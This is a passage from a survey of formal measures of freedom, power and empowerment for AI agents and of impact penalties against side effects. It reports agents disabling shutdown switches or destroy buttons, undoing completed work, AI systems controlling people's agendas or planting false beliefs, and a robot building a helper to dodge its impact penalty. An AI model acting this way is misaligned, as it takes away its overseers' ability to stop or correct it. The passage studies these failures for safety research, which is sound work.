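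Bervoets instead ranks game forms. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not what the players want. One player ranks game forms by their own preference over outcomes, without knowing anyone else's preferences. Bervoets characterises two rules:

- Max compares the best outcome that any combination of actions allows.
- MaxMin finds the worst outcome that could follow each of the player's own actions, and compares the best of these. This is the result that the player can guarantee.

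If the office agent wants invoice 2 paid, the new action raises its position under Max but not under MaxMin, because the checker might hold the request. Bervoets gives the example of a non-smoker who likes other diners to enjoy themselves. He is pleased if they smoke a little but miserable if they smoke a lot. Max ranks a restaurant with a smoking area above one without, and MaxMin does the reverse.

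Max and MaxMin both satisfy a version of Kreps's axiom for indirect utility, and both rank game forms with only one possible outcome as the player ranks those outcomes. Giving other people more actions never makes the player less free under Max, and never makes the player freer under MaxMin. Each rule also needs an axiom about adding a single action. For Max, adding an action to another person's set can't make the player freer if replacing the whole set with that action would be worse for the player, and MaxMin uses the mirror image of this axiom.

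Bervoets considers MaxMin the more acceptable of the two but is satisfied with neither, since free speech lets other people both inform and insult us. Both rules also evaluate a whole game form by a single outcome, and with only one player they reduce to indirect utility. They still suggest two useful measures. An evaluator worried that several AI agents might cooperate should look at the best they could achieve together for some goal, while someone who wants to know what power is left to people should ask what people can guarantee whatever the agents do.

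### Freedom and power over others

A third approach is to hold the other players' choices fixed and see what one player could change. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2026) does this for procedures that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as votes and rules for allocating goods. It covers only procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could bring about by changing her report while the others' reports stay the same. Her freedom is this menu described only by what matters to her, and her power over others is the menu described by what matters to them.

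In one example, three people take turns choosing one of three objects, a, b and c. The second and third people both like a best and c least.

| First person takes | Second gets | Third gets |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| b | a | c |
| c | a | b |

The first person can get any of three objects, so her freedom is 3. Her power over the other two together is also 3, because each of her choices leaves them with a different pair of objects. Her power over the second person alone is 2, because he gets either a or b.

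Basteck and Lojkine prove that a person's freedom equals her power over others whenever two conditions hold. The first is that she cannot change what others get without changing what she gets, which economists call being non-bossy. The second is that she cannot change what she gets without affecting somebody else. The first condition alone ensures that her power over others is no greater than her freedom, and the second alone ensures that it is no smaller. Votes meet both conditions because everyone gets the same result. In a majority vote among three people, a voter's menu has two outcomes if the other two disagree and one if they agree. If the others vote by tossing coins, the menu's average size is 1.5. In any yes-or-no vote, the average size is one plus the probability of casting the deciding vote, which is what the standard indices of voting power measure.

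They also connect freedom with welfare. Suppose any outcome that matters to a person could turn out to be her favourite. Then one procedure never leaves her worse off than another exactly when the menu it gives her always includes every option the other would give her. As with Foster's unanimity ranking, this is because any missing option might be the one she likes best.

Bossiness seems to capture something important about AI agents. If the office agent cares only about invoices and can lock an employee out without affecting any of them, it has power over her that its own freedom does not account for. But judging whether an agent is bossy requires knowing what matters to it. In Basteck and Lojkine's framework, a difference between outcomes matters to an agent if the agent would care about it under at least one preference it might have. If an evaluator can't rule out that the agent cares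 about the employee's access, her access counts as part of the agent's own freedom, and the agent is not bossy however many people it can lock out. When an agent's goals are unknown, it is safer to report its power over others separately and not compare it with its freedom.

### Decisive groups and the loss of human agency

Votes can also be used to describe how people could lose control of collective decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the decisive group as its basic unit. Social choice theorists usually call a group decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive group is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive groups are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

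AI could reduce human agency in three ways. Organisations may remove people from decisions (disenfranchisement) or give AI systems a say in them (AI enfranchisement). AI systems may also control the agenda by determining which alternatives reach the people who decide. The example of a committee that decides by majority shows how the metrics change in the first two cases.

| Committee | Size of minimal groups | Number of minimal groups | Only people | Only AI systems |
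|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing two of the five people with AI systems leaves only one minimal group made up entirely of people. Replacing a third person removes that group and lets the AI systems decide everything if they agree.

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose five people vote on a supplier after an AI system cuts a list of twenty to three. An evaluator who counts only votes will still find ten minimal groups, all made up of people. But no supplier can win unless the system lists it, so the system should count as a member of every group that can choose a supplier. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people would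 not know about the options that AI had excluded.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal group is decisive for all choices. Boudreaux argues that people might never recover from it because the AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. None of these reasons follows from the mathematical condition. On the usual definition of "decisive", a committee of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal group that decides everything, made up of all five members. The group's membership therefore matters at least as much as the number of groups.

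### Each person's chance of reaching her goals

Decisive groups show who controls a decision, but not how much each person can achieve in her own life. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose a measure of this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, and they intend AI systems to pursue it as their objective. It starts with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which she has achieved it. Her ability to achieve goal g is C(g) = 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise,

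C(g) = γ × the average of C(g) in the next state,

where γ is a discount factor below 1, and C(g) is 0 if everything ends without success. If her assistant has one chance to send a report on the next step, succeeds 90% of the time, and γ is 0.9, her ability to get the report sent is 0.81.

POWER uses the best possible policy for each goal. Heitzig and Potham instead use a model of how the person would behave if she had that goal, including her mistakes. They also use predictions of what other people and the AI system will do.

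The score for her power is the one given earlier, I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ. Seven axioms fix its form in stages.

| What the axioms require | What this adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the goals' attainability matters, whichever goals they are; power rises continuously with each; a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect their order; unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals of some function of C(g) |
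| Shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The function curves upwards |
| Delaying all goals equally never changes the order of two situations | The function is C(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| A person's powers in two unrelated areas add up | The logarithm |

The axiom about equally attainable goals is a form of independence. It plays much the same role as independence in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, since it allows us to score the goals separately and add the results. The axiom about delay rules out nearly every curve except the logarithm. Using the logarithm never changes which of two situations gives one person more power, but it can affect the comparison once we combine several people's scores.

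A person who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k. This score counts goals instead of options, and near-duplicates cause the same problem as before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but the score then depends on how finely we describe the states, as empowerment does.

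They favour setting ζ at 2, partly for symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each a goal. A person with full control scores 2 bits, and one who gets the same outcome whatever she does scores 0. If chance alone picks the outcome, she scores (1 − ζ) × 2, which is −2 when ζ is 2. Empowerment would be 0 in both of the last two cases.

A deeper problem with using predictions of what the AI system will do is that people who depend on its goodwill can score as powerful. Basteck and Lojkine note that the slave of a benevolent master may live well without power. If the master reliably carried out the slave's every wish, the slave's C(g) would be high for every goal, and so would the slave's score. Likewise, an office agent that could lock an employee out doesn't lower her score if everyone expects it never to do so. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small probability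 that it will break down or start to minimise human power. The score would then reflect some of the danger of depending on the system, but somebody would have to choose the probability.

### Adding up people

To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people, I is each person's score, and ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula opposes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P falls to 0.68. If one person has 1 bit, P stays below 1 however much power the other gains.

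Most of the axioms resemble those for goals. They include anonymity among people, independence and invariance to delay, and a requirement that adding an infinitely powerful person doesn't change the total. The formula's aversion to inequality requires one of two further axioms. Either moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one always raises the total, or some losses to one person are so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. For example, if everyone starts with 1 bit of power and one person loses it, no gain to one other person can compensate when ξ = 1, and no gain to seven others can when ξ = 3.

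Oddly, P falls whenever a person with finite power joins the population, even if nobody else loses anything, because each such person adds a positive term to the formula's sum. Heitzig and Potham's model fixes the list of people, but they note that using the model on a large scale would raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

The full objective also combines P over time and over uncertain futures. It discounts later power and penalises uncertainty and unevenness across periods. The system then chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, because its model may be wrong and the score may omit something important about power.

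### How many options to offer

An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many distinct outcomes as possible. Heitzig and Potham's measure sets a finite limit on the number of options because people make more mistakes with longer menus.

Suppose a person chooses among k options, each of which achieves a different goal. In a standard model of imperfect choice, the option she wants has a weight of e^b and each of the others has a weight of 1, where b measures how rational she is. She picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight, so she gets what she wants with probability

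c = e^b / (e^b + k − 1).

This is the same for each of the k goals, so her power is log₂(k × c^ζ). One more option raises k but lowers c. Setting the derivative to zero gives ζk = e^b + k − 1, and therefore

k = (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With b = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
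| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

The second column makes the recommendation look less attractive, because with 19 options she picks the wrong one nearly half the time. More careful choosers don't do much better, because the system offers them longer menus. Unless b is very small, the chance of success at the best menu size is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is a half when ζ is 2. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the menu to nine or ten options and raises her success rate to about 70%. An assistant for decisions where mistakes are serious would need a much higher ζ than the value Heitzig and Potham favour.

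The same approach gives the system a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives or confirms an order wrongly 10% of the time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting the right result is 0.89. Asking once raises it to 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, slightly less than asking once, because it adds delay and more chances to answer wrongly.

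### A system that disables its own destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether such a system would let people switch it off. In their model, a person has more power when the system is active than when it isn't, because it helps her. The system can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each button gives her an extra bit of power while it works, because she has another choice.

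For most values of the model's parameters, the system leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because she can end a pause but destruction would permanently deprive her of the system's help. It also disables the pause button if she is very likely to press it or if the system's help is very valuable to her.

This result depends on treating each button press as an event with a fixed probability. In practice, people would most want to destroy a system that had begun to do harm, and they would then benefit from losing its "help". A system that treated a press as evidence of a fault might not interfere with the button. In the current model, the higher a system's estimate of its own usefulness, the less willing it is to let people stop it, and that estimate may be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the system's model of the world could lead to wishful thinking.

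Heitzig and Potham expect other behaviour that people may not welcome, although they have not analysed it formally. A system that does research for people may make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. The objective does not penalize this. The system might also give people false beliefs about each other's plans if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they increase human power as measured by the formula, so they may not be undesirable. This reply assumes that the formula captures what matters about power, which is the point in dispute.

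### Training assistants to empower their users

Experiments on empowering people have mostly used versions of empowerment rather than Heitzig and Potham's measure. In 2020, Yuqing Du and co-authors trained assistants to increase a simulated person's empowerment, which they estimated by simulating random actions. In 2024, Vivek Myers and co-authors instead used effective empowerment, which is easier to learn in large environments. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states, given how she actually behaves. Options she never uses add nothing to it, so it is not strictly a measure of her menu.

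Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) write in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that this earlier work typically used simple grids or environments like video games. They applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. When a programmer types something predictable, her keystrokes carry little information about the finished program, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real decision to make.

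The assistant's training data came from attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated how likely the text after the cut was, and the assistant was trained to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. The method needs no ratings from people and no guess about what the programmer wants. However, it is only loosely connected to empowerment. The information in an action can't exceed the uncertainty about that action, and the method estimates this upper limit from a single example.

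Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. On average, their method achieved a success rate 192% higher than that of an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the programmer's text.

They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the new method, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

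| | New method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 participants, 14 (about 78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. About 61% found its suggestions more relevant, a result that could easily be due to chance.

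These results are good evidence that programmers like an assistant that limits its suggestions, but weaker evidence that the assistant empowered them. The new assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, which people might prefer for other reasons. Each person accepted about 17 of them, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. The study's measures also don't show whether people had more control over the finished program.

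### Bystanders who lose power

An assistant that empowers its user may take power from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a five-by-five grid with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach goals that keep moving, while the assistant moves boxes that can block their way. The researchers trained assistants either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps with what it would be if the assistant acted at random.

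They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

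The difference between the two kinds of training is statistically significant only in the last two rows. The assistants that inferred goals often froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated its movements as interference. The assistants trained on empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculations already treated the bystander's movements as random. Greater ability therefore led to more harm when assistants were trained to infer goals, but not when they were trained on empowerment.

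The percentages don't show how much power the bystander lost, and they depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the bystander lost power by this measure, though it would have lost none compared with having no assistant.

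Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. An assistant trained to empower only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum also treats 3 bits for the user and 1 for the bystander as equal to 2 bits each, while Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks the equal split higher. Both objectives require the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

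## Penalties for changing what can be reached

Yang and colleagues' figures depended on comparing each assistant with one that acts at random. An impact penalty also requires choosing a baseline against which to measure changes in what the agent can reach.

The penalties are meant to prevent side effects that nobody thought to forbid. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore give the agent a total reward of

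task reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the present state, s′ is a baseline state, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Most proposals measure the distance between the two states as

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

Here x runs over a list of goals, Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could achieve goal x from state s, and wₓ is the goal's weight. The function f determines which changes count and might, for example, keep losses but set gains to zero. A designer therefore has to choose a way of measuring menus, a baseline and a rule about which changes count, in any combination.

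The penalty's strength, β, can be set to allow tasks that require some damage. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from making an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify the penalty for breaking a vase.

### Three designs

Relative reachability uses states as the goals. The reachability of state y from state s is

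R(s; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over policies. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. If we ignore delay and nothing is left to chance, each R is 1 or 0, and the penalty is the share of states that the agent can no longer reach. This is a form of counting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights for states that people care about more, which makes it weighted counting.

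The formula compares the two menus state by state instead of subtracting one total from another. An agent gets no credit for new options, so it can't make up for destroying an important option by creating a few worthless ones. A penalty for losing empowerment would lack this protection. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, because it has lost some reachable states and gained others.

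Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the designer uses only to calculate the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal perfectly. Dividing by the second sum makes the units of reward irrelevant. It also makes λ easier to interpret. If finishing a task ends the episode, the agent loses its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal, so the fraction equals 1 and the penalty equals λ. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for finishing is left with 1 − λ, and it never finishes if λ is above 1.

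Each Qᵢ is an indirect utility, so the penalty treats a menu as a vector of indirect utilities. It compares menus on each goal separately and then adds up the sizes of the differences, whereas POWER averages over goals before comparing. If the office agent loses the ability to pay invoices but gains an equally valuable ability to change passwords, its average success might not change, but the penalty counts both changes.

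The third design rewards an agent for remaining able to do other jobs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a bonus of

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ],

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s. D(s) is 1 if the present task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The sum is an average of best results over uncertain goals, so it has Kreps's form and values flexibility.

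| Design | What it records for each menu | Kind of ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | How easily the agent can reach each state | Weighted counting |
| Attainable utility preservation | The best achievable reward for each auxiliary goal | A vector of indirect utilities |
| Future tasks | Average success at an unknown later task | Flexibility |

The designs overlap more than they appear to in the table. If every state is an equally likely future task, valuing flexibility again means counting states. Krakovna and colleagues show that the future-task bonus with a baseline added creates the same incentives as relative reachability in any deterministic environment.

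### One vase and ten patterns of shards

Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms and can break a vase but not mend it. If we record only which room the robot is in and whether the vase is intact, there are four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact, but only two after breaking it. If we ignore delay, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, which is the fraction of states the robot can no longer reach.

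Now suppose the description distinguishes ten patterns of shards, and the robot can produce any of them by choosing how to knock the vase over. There are now 22 states, two with the vase intact and 20 with it broken. Once the vase has broken into one pattern, the robot can reach only that pattern, in either room. It loses 20 of the 22 states, so the penalty rises to 0.91, even though only the description has changed.

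The penalty can also fall. If the pattern is random, each of the 20 shard states has a reachability of only 0.1 while the vase is intact. Breaking the vase then loses 2 for the intact states and 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 for the patterns that didn't occur. The total loss is 3.8 out of 22, a penalty of 0.17.

This is the problem of near-duplicates again, and smaller weights don't solve it. Suppose the intact states share half the total weight and the 20 broken states share the other half. If the robot can choose the pattern, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.95, with 0.5 from the intact states and 0.45 from the nine lost patterns. The penalty returns to 0.5 only if somebody decides that all the patterns count as the same result.

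Attainable utility is less sensitive to the description in this case, but still depends on it. Suppose the auxiliary goals give each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot is very patient. The best of n states is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so breaking the vase reduces the average from 0.80 to 0.67 with four states, a loss of 0.13 before scaling, and from 0.96 to 0.67 with 22 states, a loss of 0.29. The loss with 22 states falls back to 0.13 if every goal gives the ten patterns the same reward.

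Counting states also handles repeated damage badly. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability partly because a simpler penalty, based on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. But each vase doubles the number of possible states, and breaking it halves the number that remain reachable, so under relative reachability the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds only 0.001. An agent that has to break a few things for its task therefore has little reason to be careful with the rest. If the goals were "vase 1 is intact", "vase 2 is intact" and so on, every broken vase would add the same amount to the penalty.

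### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer who will eat it. Once the customer does, the agent can never reach a state with the sushi intact. An agent penalized for this loss has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

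The future-task bonus causes the same behaviour if it has no baseline. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. Preventing the change keeps both states available for later tasks. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by interfering whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ)F(1), where F(s) is the probability that a later task requires state s and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if a later task is at least 100 times as likely to require state 1 as state 0.

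The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for that. In the future-task design, the value of a task becomes γ to the power of max(n, n′), where n is the number of steps the agent needs and n′ is the number it would need from the baseline state. A task that is impossible from the baseline adds nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to keep it possible.

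This baseline can cause offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own good work. Suppose a robot gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot did nothing, the vase would break, so the intact vase is a deviation from the baseline and the robot receives a penalty at every step. It can avoid further penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

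Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the robot is penalized only once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling when the next step begins, and by then it will break even if the agent does nothing.

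A similar gap arises with off-switches. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step on which it is running. If the agent disables the switch now, it collects 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. If it does nothing now, it could still disable the switch on the next step and collect 249. The difference is only 1, although disabling the switch is worth 250 compared with shutdown. The solution is to use a model of the environment to look further ahead, comparing what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing for a while with what happens if it does nothing throughout.

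Looking ahead doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. In the inaction baseline the vase stays intact, so an agent compared with that baseline would close the door.

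| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were at the start | The agent takes away the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | How things would be if the agent had never acted | The agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be without the agent's latest action | The agent leaves the door open |

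Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is welcome. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that the open door was only a means to the task, while keeping the vase intact was the purpose of rescuing it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward could outweigh new side effects, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown to keep receiving rewards. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved.

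Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone has to specify this baseline for each kind of task.

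Some environments are also so sensitive that any action changes almost everything that happens later. Lindner and colleagues argue that in these environments a strong penalty would stop the agent from acting at all, and a penalty weak enough to let it act might not prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting small consequences, unless the measure gives a slightly different breeze less weight than a hurricane.

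### Losses, gains and the agent's own power

Relative reachability penalises only losses of reachability, so its penalty is zero when every state is at least as reachable as it would be from the baseline. This is a unanimity test like Foster's, with the states as goals. It fits the aim of avoiding damage, but it doesn't limit the agent's power, since an agent could gain control of the whole company network without a penalty.

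Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in what an agent can achieve, including gains its designers would not mind. Turner and colleagues give shutdown as the reason. Suppose the designers notice a mistake and are about to switch the agent off to correct it. After shutdown the agent can achieve almost none of its auxiliary goals, so disabling the switch leaves it able to achieve far more than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone does not count this gain, while a penalty on all changes can penalise it heavily.

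| Action | Only losses count | Only gains count | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a vase | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |
| Get access to the company's bank account | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Disable an off-switch that is about to work | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Shut itself down unprompted | Penalty | No penalty | Penalty |

A rule therefore limits the agent's own power only if it counts gains. Counting losses as well protects the environment and removes any incentive for the agent to shut itself down just to reduce its power. The disadvantage of counting gains is that useful work often increases what an agent can do. For example, a robot that repairs a broken lift is penalised because it can now reach more floors. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes.

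### Tests in grid worlds

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these designs mainly in tiny simulated grids that an agent moves around, with each level allowing one particular mistake. The results show which incentives a formula creates, but provide little evidence about whether it would work for an agent with thousands of tools and files.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline, measure and rule, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scaled performance so that the best possible behaviour scored 1 and the mistake scored 0. In the sushi level, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two. In a level where the shortest route pushes a box irretrievably into a corner, both avoided the mistake with every baseline. The simpler penalty for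 being unable to return to the baseline always failed there, because moving the box in any direction was irreversible and incurred the same penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested five levels, using 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. Each agent got 1 point for finishing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 points from its final score, but the agent never observed this penalty. Most agents could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. Each variant in the table differs from the full method in one design choice.

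| Agent | Leave crate movable | Don't hit person | Leave off-switch alone | Don't put vase back | Don't block pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full attainable utility method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
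| No model for looking ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

In these tests, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and it failed only the two levels where those choices would be expected to cause failure. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with their baseline and rule. The tests are therefore good evidence about baselines and about counting gains, but not about whether auxiliary goals are a better measure than reachable states. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with an inaction baseline, agents disabled an off-switch when only losses counted and left it alone when gains counted too. The two groups' results differ for the starting-state baseline, which prevented the agent from disabling the switch in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment but not in Turner and colleagues'.

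The future-task experiments used sushi, vase and box levels, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can reach them faster by jamming boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of mistakes per episode at the end of training.

| Addition to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
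| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Krakovna and colleagues' exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. Their neural network could be used on the puzzle, but its agent still made about a third as many mistakes as an agent with no bonus. Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, since it requires the reachability of every state from every other state. A world with a million states has a trillion such pairs.

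### SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. A small disturbance can spread a long way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), the paper that introduced it, said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

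Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli attempted this the following year in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Their agents earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The task reward did not protect green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from what it would have been without the agent. They trained each agent for at least five million steps, usually on four sets of eight levels with five runs per set, and tested it on the levels it had trained on.

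Random goals over every possible screen would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal, the output of a neural network that compressed the agent's view into one number. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
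| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while new ones appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the reward in only one. Turner and colleagues suggest that the surprising improvement in reward may have occurred because the penalty helped the agent to learn. An agent with a cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differ from the start, caused fewer side effects than theirs in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but it also earned less reward. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

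These results support the penalty as a way of avoiding side effects, but they are weaker evidence that it limits power. A single auxiliary goal probably worked because destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve at once. But an agent could gain many other abilities without becoming any better at that one goal.

### Building a helper that holds the power

The penalties measure what one particular agent could do. In the post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent can avoid them by building a helper and letting the helper have the power.

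In the post's example, a robot gets its reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to press a red one. The robot builds a second robot from parts lying nearby and programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the blue-button goal. At every stage, the first robot's best way of pressing the red button is still to walk there itself, and this takes as long as it would have otherwise, so there is no change to penalise. From then on the first robot does nothing, which is never penalised under a stepwise baseline, and the second robot acts without restrictions.

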